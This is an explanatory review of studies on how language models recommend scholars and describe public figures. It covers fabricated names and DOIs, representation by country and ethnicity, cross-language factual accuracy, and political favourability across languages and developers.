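When a student asks a chatbot to suggest a supervisor, researchers can use databases such as OpenAlex to check whether each recommended scholar exists and works in the requested field and country. These databases record what scholars have published, when, and from which institution. No such test exists for a model's choice of the greatest poet or a good role model. The databases also list other scholars the model could have named, but they don't record how well anyone supervises students.

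### Real physicists, wrong details

In the first of three studies called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models from 2023 and 2024 for physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society. Some requests were for the most influential physicists, and others specified a subfield, a decade or a career stage. All were in English. The researchers repeated each request three times a day for a month and looked up the names among the society's 468,090 authors.

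When asked for influential people, experts in a subfield or people active in a particular decade, most models named real physicists more than 80% of the time. They were much worse at choosing physicists who fit the request. Fewer than three-quarters of the physicists they recommended for the 1950s or the 2000s were active then, and even the best model got the career stage right only slightly more than half the time.

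For each expert they named in a subfield, the models also had to give a paper and its DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. In condensed matter physics, the largest subfield with about 86,000 authors, the best model gave a real author and a real paper, both in the right subfield, for 28% of the experts it named. In physics education, which has about 1,000 authors, no model exceeded 1%. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, listed the same DOI for every expert in physics education, and it didn't belong to any publication.

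Espín-Noboa and Méndez later put similar requests to 22 newer models. About 90% of the names from DeepSeek's models, the most accurate family, belonged to real physicists. Every family was much worse at getting the subfield or career stage right. Among ordinary requests, those for early-career physicists produced the most names that matched nobody. A student needs the name, subfield and career stage all to be right, so the share of real names overstates how useful these lists are.

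### Are American scholars over-represented?

Physicists working in the United States make up about 30% of the society's authors, but more than half of the people recommended in each of Barolo and colleagues' tasks. The models also overrepresented White physicists and underrepresented Asian ones relative to their shares of the society's authors.

The 20-point gap doesn't show that models prefer Americans to equally distinguished physicists from elsewhere, because the prompts asked for "leading scientists". The people named were, on average, at or above the 70th percentile of authors for publications and citations, and nearly half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates. Americans are probably more common among the most cited physicists than among all authors, in which case an accurate list of leading physicists would also be more than 30% American. Working out how much of the gap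 the models added would require knowing the American share of the most cited authors.

*Who Gets Recommended?* reached the opposite conclusion, that models show no significant bias towards scholars from developed countries. Its researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four branches of artificial intelligence. They compared the answers with their own lists of 50 per field, chosen by citation count and their own judgement. They found no significant difference in the scholars' gender, race or their countries' level of development. The models named slightly more people from developing countries than the researchers did, though this could easily be chance.

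The two results are compatible because Barolo and colleagues compare the models' lists with everyone who has published in the society's journals, while *Who Gets Recommended?* compares them with an elite.

The finding of no bias is also weak evidence by itself, because a test with 50 names on each side would usually miss a difference of ten percentage points. The researchers counted every country without a "very high" score on the Human Development Index as developing, including China. A large share of developing-country scholars in artificial intelligence may therefore reflect a large number of Chinese scholars, and we can't use it to draw conclusions about Kenya or Peru.

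The models also did best in these four fields. The researchers had first tried interdisciplinary topics such as ethical AI, but dropped them because most of the recommended papers were fake. Even in the chosen fields, the precision of the recommended papers was only 20% for Claude, 15% for GPT-4o and 3% for GLM-4.

### Ethnicity guessed from names

All these comparisons of ethnic groups depend on software that guesses ethnicity from a name. Barolo and colleagues tested their software on 460 authors whose backgrounds people had looked up online. It recognised 99% of the Asian scholars, but only 69% of the Latino, 65% of the White and 63% of the Black ones, and left the rest unlabelled. A database with equal numbers of Asian and White physicists would appear to have about one and a half times as many Asian physicists as White ones. Asian scholars are the largest group among the society's authors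 by this count, but the software may be partly responsible.

The finding that models over-represent White physicists is more reliable. If the software misses the same proportion of White names on the models' lists as in the whole database, the errors largely cancel out. But that assumption could be wrong if famous physicists' names are easier to classify.

Labels for race also vary between programs. *Who Gets Recommended?* compared its labels with those of two other programs and found moderate agreement with one (a kappa of 0.56 to 0.68) and poor agreement with the other (0.33 to 0.38).

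People also struggle to infer race from names. The two people who labelled names for Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues disagreed most often over whether a scholar was White or Black. The researchers' software was trained mostly on American data, including Florida's voter register. This is a particular problem for South Africa, where many people have names that are rare in Florida and where any claim about representation depends heavily on telling Black and White scholars apart.

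Gender is easier to infer, but about 28% of the physicists in Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' database still have no gender label, compared with under 7% of the sociologists.

### One request, five countries

A prompt can point to a country without naming it. Barolo and colleagues asked for physicists similar to a randomly chosen man who had a Spanish name, and all the Llama models they tested suggested people with Latino names. The models seem to have matched the name instead of the research, though this is only one example.

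Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues explicitly varied the country in their prompts, setting them in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. They wrote the prompts in English, German and Spanish, and asked for scholars in two subfields each of biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. They requested one, five or ten junior or senior professors, on behalf of either a student looking for a supervisor or a director looking for staff. The researchers sent each of the 2,160 prompts ten times to each of 43 models, for a total of 928,800 queries. The models ranged from tiny open ones to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

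The table shows which factor explained most of the variation in each score, measured by omega squared.

| Score | Most important factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | Model | 41% |
| Refusal | Model | 37% |
| Same names when repeated | Model | 25% |
| Scholar works in the right field | Number of names requested | 24% |
| Scholar has the right seniority | Seniority requested | 31% |
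| Scholar works in the right country | Country in the prompt | 22% |
| Diversity of countries | Country in the prompt | 31% |
| Diversity of ethnic groups | Country in the prompt | 24% |
| Parity by ethnicity | Country in the prompt | 10% |
| Parity by gender | Number of names requested | 16% |
| Parity by publications | Number of names requested | 43% |
| Parity by citations | Number of names requested | 42% |

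The language of the prompt had a negligible influence on every score. One of its larger effects was that Spanish prompts produced usable answers about four percentage points more often than English ones. Whether the request came from a student or a director also made little difference. The choice of model determined whether there was a usable list, but explained only 2–7% of the variation in measures of who was on it, such as the diversity of countries or parity by ethnicity.

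The share of scholars who worked in the right country was about 18 points higher for prompts set in Japan than for those set in Germany, and about 30 points lower for those set in Ecuador. The detailed results point to Ecuador as the country with less factual lists, although the paper's abstract singles out South Africa. Compared with Germany, prompts set in South Africa lowered the share of scholars in the right country but slightly raised the share in the right field. South Africa stands out more clearly for parity, which was lower than for Germany on all four measures.

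It is debatable whether recommending a scholar in another country is a mistake. A student in Ecuador may be happy to hear about a supervisor in Spain, but the scoring counts that answer as wrong. The prompt's wording is also ambiguous. In an opening such as "You are a PhD student seeking an advisor in Japan", either the student or the supervisor could be the one in Japan. The researchers treat the country as part of the user's identity, but the prompt gives that identity to the model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users merely mention where they live.

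The lists for Japan scored high on accuracy and low on diversity, largely because the two measures conflict. A list of ten scholars who all work in Japan gets the highest possible score for accuracy of country and zero for diversity of countries. Most of them will probably be Japanese, so the list will also score low on ethnic diversity. If a model can produce only three scholars in Ecuador and fills the other seven places with people from elsewhere, the list scores higher on diversity because those seven are in the wrong country.

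The paper gives conflicting accounts of gender diversity in the lists for Japan. According to the main text, these lists were more diverse than those for Germany, but according to the appendix, placing the user in Japan reduced gender diversity.

Parity has a similar problem, because the researchers compare every list with scholars worldwide. Lists from prompts set in Ecuador and South Africa scored about 0.12 lower on ethnic parity than those from prompts set in Germany. But a list that perfectly represented Ecuador's scholars would also differ from scholars worldwide. To test whether a model treats groups within a country fairly, researchers would need to compare its list with the scholars who work in that country.

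Japan's lists also contained the most cited and most published scholars, though merged database records may account for part of this.

Asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of scholars in the right field by about 42 percentage points, the share in the right country by 22 and the share at the right career stage by 13. Some of the 42-point drop may come from matching errors, since the matching often failed to recognise a correct field. Even so, a user who needs a specialist would probably do better to ask for a few names at a time.

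Longer lists scored higher on parity, but the rise was smaller than random selection would produce. The researchers divided scholars into thirds by number of publications. A single name always scores about 0.33, and ten names drawn at random would average about 0.82. In the experiment, parity rose by only 0.35, to roughly 0.68. This suggests that the lists over-represent one third, presumably the most published scholars, although names that matched no record also shorten the lists and lower the score.

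Larger models and those that reason before answering were more accurate, but their lists were not noticeably more representative. Seven models scored above the median on both technical quality and parity. Qwen3-32B had the highest technical score but scored below the median on parity.

### Why language mattered so little

Language hardly changed which scholars the models recommended, which is surprising because asking in Russian raised Popov's naming rate by 37 points in the study of disputed inventions. Nobody has tested why, and the explanations below are interpretation.

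The scores describe the make-up of a list, so they would miss an effect of language that replaced some scholars with similar ones. The statistical analysis also averages each language's effect over all five countries, because it has separate terms for language and country but none for their combination. The in-language advantage depends on that combination. If asking in German raised the share of scholars in the right country by 10 points for Germany and lowered it by 2.5 points for each of the other four countries, the average effect of German would be zero.

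Every prompt also stated the country, so the language added little information. When a user asks in Russian for an inventor, by contrast, the language may be the only hint of what they have in mind. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point to similar results for opinions. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that telling a model to adopt a country's perspective changed its answers more than asking in that country's language.

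The choice of three European languages with plenty of training text probably mattered too. Scholars in most countries publish largely in English, so a model may well have learned about a German biologist mainly from English papers, whatever language the student uses. Prompts set in Japan were never in Japanese, so the experiment can't show which scholars a student asking in Japanese would get.

The data are public, so anyone could check part of this without a new experiment by comparing how much the names overlap between languages with how much they overlap within each language.

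### Co-authors recalled by region

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, tested what models recall about scholars rather than which scholars they recommend. They gave DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B a scholar's name and field and asked for the scholar's main co-authors, without a web search. The 1,596 scholars came from ten disciplines and eight regions, with about 100 highly cited and 100 less cited scholars in each region. All had at least 100 citations.

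The score for each scholar is the share of real co-authors whose surname the model produced:

score = co-authors whose surname matches one in the answer ÷ co-authors on record

Average scores, with Google Scholar and OpenAlex as the record:

| Model | Google Scholar, highly cited | Google Scholar, less cited | OpenAlex, highly cited | OpenAlex, less cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
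| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Models recalled the co-authors of highly cited scholars up to about twice as well. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest this is because reference lists repeatedly name highly cited scholars with their co-authors, which gives a model many chances to learn the names together.

The OpenAlex scores are much too generous. OpenAlex lists an average of 172 co-authors per scholar, compared with 15 in Google Scholar, but the researchers divide by whichever number is smaller. They also accept surnames that are only roughly alike, so "Wang" matches "Yang" and "Kim" matches "Lim". A single guess of "Wang" could count as finding Wang, Yang and Tang. These choices raise the scores of scholars with many co-authors, who are usually highly cited, and of those whose colleagues have short surnames, as many do in East Asia.

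When answers had to match Google Scholar records almost exactly, DeepSeek R1's recall was 0.11 for highly cited scholars and 0.03 for the others. Recall was therefore much lower than the main results suggest, and the relative gap between the two groups was larger. The researchers also removed answers in which a model gave up or produced a list with no support in the records. Such failures are probably more common for less cited scholars, so leaving them out may hide part of the gap.

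Kalhor and Mashhadi report more equal treatment in parts of Africa, but the evidence is weak. With Google Scholar as the record, the gap between highly and less cited scholars wasn't significant in sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek R1 or in North Africa for Mixtral. With OpenAlex, the gap was significant in every region for both models. Llama 4 Scout showed a significant gap in sub-Saharan Africa with either record.

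A small gap can also mean that a model recalls everyone in a region badly. If the most cited scholars in a region have fewer citations than those in North America, we would expect a smaller gap there even from a model that treats all regions alike. The results are good evidence that fame helps recall, but they don't show that any region is free of the problem.

### Asking for a different list

Users who find a list too narrow can ask for a more diverse one. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested this by requesting 100 physicists under conditions such as equal numbers of men and women, only women, a balance of ethnic groups, or only people with fewer than 1,000 citations.

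Asking for balance between particular groups made the lists more diverse in that respect but hardly in any other. A general request for diversity reliably improved only the gender balance. In both cases, more of the names did not match a real physicist in the database.

Accuracy was lowest when the request was for only women, only Black physicists or only people with few citations. A model has to go well beyond the most famous names to find 100 people in any of these groups, so it probably runs out of physicists it can recall and starts inventing names. Some of the names counted as wrong may belong to real people who don't publish in the American Physical Society's journals, so the lists may be somewhat more accurate than measured.

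Models also refused more often when prompts specified an ethnicity, often on the grounds that choosing people by race is discriminatory. The wording may partly explain this, since the prompts asked for physicists with "perceived Black names". A model might well respond differently to a student who asks for Black physicists to invite to a conference.

Raising the temperature made the names vary more from one answer to the next, but the mix of genders, ethnic groups and levels of prominence stayed about the same. Most models also produced more unusable lists and more names that matched nobody.

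Espín-Noboa and Méndez also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which lets a model look people up instead of relying on recall. Accuracy stayed high or improved slightly, but the lists became less diverse in gender and ethnicity, perhaps because search engines also favour prominent people. With search, Flash returned a usable list less often on every task, and Pro did so on most tasks. No method they tested improved both accuracy and parity.

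These results come from two models by one developer, so they are limited evidence about today's chatbots, many of which routinely search the web. Weak evidence suggests that language matters more with search. In Żatuchin's test of questions about estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers, the search-connected models named a person in 36.7% of answers to English questions and 15.6% of answers to the same questions in local languages. The test had only nine pairs of questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

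Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend that developers have a model suggest candidates and a separate program match them to a database and add sources. This would catch invented names and wrong affiliations. It wouldn't add scholars the model never suggested, so a fairer list would also need candidates drawn from the database itself.

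## Accounts of the same person in different languages

Even when the user chooses the person, the model determines what the user reads about them. Accounts in two languages can differ in accuracy (the share of claims that are true) and in favourability (how good an impression they give of the person). Accuracy and favourability need separate tests because a biography can be flattering or hostile whether or not it is accurate.

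### Checking biographies claim by claim

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, asked models for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. They chose national leaders because every country has one and people write about them in many languages. Their method has four steps:

1. The model receives the request "Write a biography of {name}" in English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean or Bengali.
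2. GPT-3.5 translates the biography into English. Google Translate was unsuitable because it sometimes changed the person's gender partway through.
3. Mistral-7B, a small open model, splits the translation into short claims that each state one fact.
4. Mistral-7B and a second program compare each claim with the person's English Wikipedia article.

The resulting score, known as FActScore, is a simple proportion:

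FActScore = claims the article supports ÷ all claims in the biography

The table gives GPT-4's average scores by prompt language and by the continent of the leader's country.

| Prompt language | Africa | America | Asia | Europe | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| German | 62.2% | 64.2% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| Swahili | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
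| English | 60.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| French | 59.5% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| Bengali | 57.9% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Arabic | 49.3% | 55.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| Korean | 48.1% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Chinese | 45.3% | 50.2% | 47.9% | 51.4% | 48.7% |

The prompt language mattered more than the leader's region. Scores vary by almost 15 points across languages, but the averages over all nine languages are 59% for American leaders, 58% for European leaders, and 57% for both African and Asian leaders. Shafayat and colleagues see a Western-centric bias, since scores were highest for American leaders in six of the nine languages. However, "America" here means the whole continent, from Canada to Chile. The gap between continents in English is also small enough to be chance, because individual leaders' scores typically differ from the average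 by about nine points.

The scores of the Chinese and Korean biographies differ from the average by more than 20 points. Some of these biographies were probably about as good as the English ones and others almost entirely wrong. One possible reason is that GPT-4 didn't recognise a foreign leader's name in Chinese characters or Korean script and wrote about someone else or made things up.

The checking method accounts for part of the difference. Shafayat and colleagues tested it on English biographies that people had already checked by hand, and on translations of them into the other eight languages. It scored the English versions slightly too high and the Chinese versions about four points too low. Correcting for these errors would shrink the gap between English and Chinese from about 13 points to about 7 and put Bengali level with English.

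### Saying little and scoring well

GPT-4's biographies scored almost as high in Bengali (58%) as in English (61%), but the Bengali ones were much shorter. Suppose an English biography contains 40 claims, 24 of them correct, and a Bengali one contains 5, 3 of them correct. Both score 60%, but the English one gives the reader eight times as many correct facts. An answer that stated only the leader's name, country and office would probably score 100%.

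Vague claims also count as much as specific ones. Shafayat and colleagues give the example of "attended MIT" and "attended a renowned university", which each count as one correct claim although the first is far more informative. This may be why scores are so high in Swahili, which has little training text. GPT-4o scored 65% in Swahili and 58% in English, and it seems unlikely that its information about world leaders was better in Swahili.

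A biography can also lose points for true claims because English Wikipedia is the only reference. A fact in a Korean biography counts as an error if it appears only in Korean sources. Replacing English Wikipedia with the Korean edition wouldn't solve this. Even the 100 longest articles in a sample from Korean Wikipedia averaged only about 1,500 words after translation, compared with 5,100 for the English articles on the same people. Combining several editions worked better than using any one alone.

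### Newer tests of accuracy

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Models were already changing quickly then. GPT-3.5 scored 12% in Bengali, and GPT-4 scored 58%. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, scored 70% in English but only 36% in Bengali. No one seems to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026, but smaller models still do worse in languages with less training text.

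In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, write biographies of 50 people in English and Hindi. They published both the number of claims and the share that were correct, so readers can see the effect of making fewer claims.

| Language and training | Claims per biography | Correct claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original model | 12.7 | 5.3 | 41.3% |
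| Hindi, original model | 11.7 | 3.2 | 27.5% |
| Hindi, after full matching | 8.3 | 2.7 | 32.4% |
| Hindi, after selective matching | 10.9 | 3.6 | 32.9% |

The original model wrote almost as many claims in Hindi as in English, but fewer of the Hindi claims were correct.

The last two rows show two attempts to improve the Hindi answers. Srey and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each statement after text introducing it as true and after text introducing it as false. In full matching, they trained the model to give each Hindi statement the same two probabilities as its English translation. In selective matching, they trained it to match only the difference between the two probabilities, which indicates how strongly the model treats the statement as true.

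Both methods raised the share of correct claims by about five percentage points. But full matching reduced the number of correct claims in each biography, and the share rose only because the number of wrong claims fell even more. A reader who wants to avoid errors might still prefer those biographies. Selective matching added correct claims, but fewer than 20 across all 50 biographies, so the gain could be partly chance.

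Two other recent studies look at factual questions in general. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Made-up content was consistently more common in languages with less training text, appearing in up to 60% of the smallest model's Icelandic answers. Larger models generally did better. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) put each question to four open models many times, with varied wording, and compared how often each answer came up in each language. The answers were unstable across languages.

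*FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 facts. It found that 34% of the wrong answers confused related people or things with similar names, and another 28% gave the wrong date, such as the date of death instead of the date of birth. Mistakes like these are hard to notice in a biography because the answer still looks like an ordinary one.

### How favourably models describe political figures

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) tested how favourably 19 models described 3,991 people in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Each model received questions only in the languages it officially supported.

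The researchers first asked a model a neutral question such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the former intelligence contractor who leaked American secrets. They then opened a new conversation with the same model, presented its answer as text that "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five options, from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Models had often refused when asked directly for a moral evaluation, and hiding the origin of the text made refusals much rarer.

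The 77 combinations of model and language each produced one answer per person, for a total of 307,307 answers. The researchers kept 257,417 of these, covering 3,978 people. They discarded the rest, mostly because the model had refused to describe the person or its description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary.

Some of the missing answers are about the most politically sensitive people. YandexGPT, a Russian model, answered a question about Hunter Biden by suggesting a web search. Another Russian model, GigaChat, refused to rate a text about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. If models refuse most often where their descriptions would differ most, the remaining answers understate the differences.

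To find patterns among thousands of people, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. They then compared the average score for each tag. Nobody checked the tags systematically, but each person's tags are the same across all models and languages, so a wrong tag can obscure a pattern more easily than it can create a difference between languages.

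### Separating language from the developer's region

Asking in Chinese made descriptions of China's supporters relatively more favourable and descriptions of its critics much less favourable. Asking in Russian made descriptions relatively more favourable for supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and for critics of the West. The results for English, French and Spanish were similar to each other, with relatively high scores for people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups.

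The clearest named examples come from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), the first version of the study, which had the same title but used 17 mostly older models, 4,339 people and only English and Chinese. On average, models described these people more favourably in one language than in the other:

- **Higher in English:** Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law, two Hong Kong democracy campaigners, and Wang Jingwei, who led a Japanese-backed government in occupied China.
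- **Higher in Chinese:** the Communist leader Deng Xiaoping, Li Peng, who was premier during the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and Lei Feng, a soldier whom Chinese propaganda holds up as a model citizen.

Of the 15 models tested in both languages, 14 shifted in the same direction on the study's main measure of this difference. The developer's region can't explain the shift, because the study compared each model's answers in one language with its own answers in the other. Some names don't fit a political explanation. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader, scored relatively high in English, and the researchers could not convincingly explain the gap for Princess Mafalda of Savoy.

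The 2024 version compared Western and non-Western models in English only, to isolate the effect of the developer's region. Western models were more favourable to critics of China and to people associated with human rights and equality. Non-Western models were more favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and to critics of the European Union. This is good evidence that language alone doesn't explain the differences, but the non-Western group was small. It consisted of two Qwen models from Alibaba, one model from Baidu, and Jais from the United Arab Emirates, which the researchers tested with and without its standing instructions.

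The 2026 version has more models from outside the West, but its regional averages mix the effects of language and the developer's country. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so about half of its answers are in Russian, compared with a sixth of Claude's. The paper also compares Chinese models asked in Chinese with American models asked in English. The Chinese models were much more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and the American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Since both the language and the developer's country change, this comparison shows how much two users' answers can differ but not why.

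Models from the same country also differ when prompted in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. In Chinese, Qwen leaned more towards the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did. The developer's region is therefore a rough proxy for many choices that individual companies make.

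*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared how much the language and the choice of model affect which side a text leans towards. It tested 11 newer models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration and climate change. For every combination, the model wrote texts for one side, texts for the other side and texts under a neutral request, and the researchers calculated where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. Effects involving language accounted for 62% of the variation that depended on the model, the language or the topic, and effects involving the choice of model accounted for 12%.

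These figures describe topics, so they may not hold for people. They also leave out differences between wordings of a request given to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Those differences made up 88% of all the variation, while language made up about 7%. Buyl and colleagues used only one wording per language. Averaging over thousands of people evens out random variation between answers, but it doesn't remove an effect of the wording. If the Chinese wording happened to invite praise, it would do so for everyone, which couldn't easily explain why Deng rises and Lai falls.

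Amayuelas and colleagues also found that almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, and that no language was more conservative on every topic. This fits the results for notable people, where the largest shifts between English and Chinese mostly concern figures connected with China or communism.

### The same sentence with a different name

If a Chinese description of Jimmy Lai is less favourable than an English one, it may contain different facts, or the model may rate similar facts more negatively. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) removed the first possibility by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians, one at a time, into the same 450 sentences from European news. For example, the model had to classify "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" as positive, negative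 or neutral about X.

Seven models did this in the six languages that Buyl and colleagues used, producing nearly 25 million answers. Each sentence says the same thing about every politician, so a change in the answer must come from the name. The researchers excluded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, and wrote male and female versions of the rest.

They measured the changes with Shannon entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for groups on a list:

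inconsistency = (1 ÷ m) × Σ H(i)

Here m is the number of sentences and H(i) is the entropy of the answers to sentence i across all the names. If a model gives the same answer for every name, the entropy is 0. If it answers "positive" for 90% of the names and "neutral" for the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Every model rated the same sentences inconsistently in every language. On average, the models rated them as more positive when they were about left-wing and centrist politicians, and more negative when they were about right-wing and especially far-right ones. This pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It was also stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family, and the larger models' answers were more alike across languages.

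To check that politics was the cause, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test with invented names that suggested the same gender, age and country as the real politicians. Most of the differences between political camps disappeared, though the models still rated sentences about women slightly more positively and sentences with Russian or other non-Western names slightly more negatively. The models had evidently been reacting mainly to what they had learned about the real people.

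The effect may be weaker in Arabic, Chinese and Russian because models have fewer associations with politicians' names in those languages, and not because they are fairer. Aya-Expanse-32B, which its developer trained largely on translated text, had a stronger bias in Arabic than the other models, which fits this explanation. Translation could also contribute. Professionals translated the French and Spanish sentences, while the program DeepL translated the Russian, Chinese and Arabic ones, which were then checked manually.

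Perfect consistency is also debatable as a goal, because news sentences can be ambiguous and a human reader would use what they know about a politician to interpret them. But this doesn't justify inconsistency on plainly positive or negative sentences, and the models classified slightly more sentences correctly when the names were invented.

Most users ask models to write, but this experiment tests how they read, so it can't show whether a model would write a harsher biography of a far-right politician in Spanish than in Chinese. The two studies also concern different political divides. On the left–right spectrum, the models favoured the same side in all six languages, though to different degrees, whereas on questions of China, Russia and the West, the language changed which people the models favoured.

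### Models rating their own text

The results on reading raise a problem for Buyl and colleagues' method, because in its second stage a model rates a text that names the person. A model biased against Jimmy Lai might write a balanced description of him and then rate it as negative. Elbouanani and colleagues similarly argue that using models as evaluators may compound the models' biases.

Buyl and colleagues considered using a single judge model, but it would have applied its own political views to every text. They also considered having all 19 models rate all the texts, which would have been very expensive. They accept that their score combines how a model describes someone with how it rates that description. The score is a reasonable measure of a model's overall attitude, but users see only the description. A cheaper check would be to have several judges rate a sample of descriptions with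 the names hidden.

The ratings aren't directly comparable between languages either, because models gave higher scores overall in Arabic and Chinese and lower ones in Russian. Subtracting each language's average to correct for this can create differences that don't exist. For example, every model in every language was "very positive" about Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue hundreds of children from the Nazis. Subtracting the higher Chinese average from his Chinese scores would make the models seem less favourable to him in that language.

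Buyl and colleagues therefore leave individual scores unadjusted, look at the people with the largest gaps, and adjust only the averages for political tags. Those adjusted averages are relative, so if a tag is above average in Russian, people with that tag score well compared with other people described in Russian. Their actual scores may still be higher in English.

### People without six Wikipedia articles

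Everyone in the 2026 version has a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so models probably know something about them in each language, and the researchers can check the descriptions against the articles. This also limits the study to internationally famous people, with too many from the West, especially the United States, and too few from Africa. Not all of them are politicians; the list includes the footballer Romelu Lukaku, for example.

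The results may therefore not apply to a provincial governor or a local activist. If almost everything written about such a person is in one language, a model might repeat the view from those sources in every language, which would make the accounts more alike. Or it might have so little information in the other languages that it makes up most of the description. The national leaders in Multi-FAct are similarly prominent, so neither study covers the people models probably have the least information about.

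For the Wikipedia check, GPT-4o compared each description with the Wikipedia summary in the language of the question, so a Chinese answer had to match Chinese Wikipedia and an English one English Wikipedia. If the two editions present someone differently, the check could remove answers that agree with the other edition and so exaggerate the effect of language. Any exaggeration is probably small, since the check was meant to catch refusals and serious errors about who the person was.

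The form of each language also matters. The Chinese questions were written in simplified characters, which are official in mainland China, while Hong Kong and Taiwan officially use traditional ones. Someone in Hong Kong who asks about Jimmy Lai in traditional characters might get a different account. The Arabic questions were in the formal standard language, which may bring up official views more than the dialects most people speak would.

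### Favourable compared with what?

Buyl and colleagues reject the idea of a neutral position from which to measure bias, so they don't say which models or languages are biased. One of them, Tijl De Bie, said in an interview for Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He also said that the effects may be fairly small on their own but could add up because so many people use these models.

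The other two studies avoid the problem. Elbouanani and colleagues require only that a model read the same sentence the same way whichever politician it is about, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the politicians. Amayuelas and colleagues compare a model's neutral texts with its own arguments for each side. Neither method can establish how favourable a biography should be.

Even without a neutral standard, some accounts are clearly worse than others. Suppose a model describes Li Peng in English as the premier who declared martial law in 1989, but in Chinese it mentions only his offices and his work on the Three Gorges Dam. If every claim in the Chinese version were true, it would get a perfect FActScore. Its favourability score would probably be higher than the English version's, but the scores wouldn't show that an omission caused the difference.

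Researchers could test for this by listing the main events of a person's life and checking which of them appear in the account in each language. Historians from different countries might disagree about which events to list, but whether an account should mention martial law is a much more specific question than whether its tone is neutral.

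## Why language and nationality change which people appear

A model may leave someone out because its training text hardly mentions them, or because it has the facts but doesn't produce the name in the language of the question. It may also favour one language's account over another's, or reflect the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. There is evidence for each cause, but most of it comes from questions about facts in general, and no experiment has compared them all for notable people.

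### Unequal records of people

Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia, gives a rough idea of whose lives people have documented. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, counted 6.5 million people in the database as of August 2026. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenships recorded in Wikidata. The United States alone accounts for 9.5% of those citizenships.

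These shares are approximate because only 38% of the people have a recorded citizenship, and people with several citizenships count more than once. The shares also depend on who has been entering data. For example, Czech makes up more than 7% of the entries for languages people speak or write, although its speakers are about 0.15% of the world's population.

Everyone in the data has a name in English, but only 41.5% have one in Mandarin, 18.2% in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. Even fewer have a short description in these last two languages, 8.4% in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili. A model asked in Hindi may therefore have to write a name that rarely or never appeared in Hindi script in its training data.

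Americans make up an even larger share of the people a model can describe than of the people in Wikidata. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed GPTKB, a collection of 100 million statements extracted from GPT-4.1. Its makers asked the model for facts about one subject, picked out the new names in the answer, then repeated the process for each name. GPTKB covers 1.2 million people.

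| Nationality | Share in GPTKB | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| French | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| Chinese | about 1% | 17.6% |

Ghosh and colleagues put the share of English-speaking nations at almost 44%, but that counts only the United States and Britain. Adding Canada and Australia raises it to about half.

All the requests to GPT-4.1 were in English, and each new name came from an earlier answer, so the method probably found English-speaking people more easily. A crawl in Chinese might well find far more Chinese people. Some entries are also wrong. A judge model checked a sample against web pages and found 74% of the statements about people to be true.

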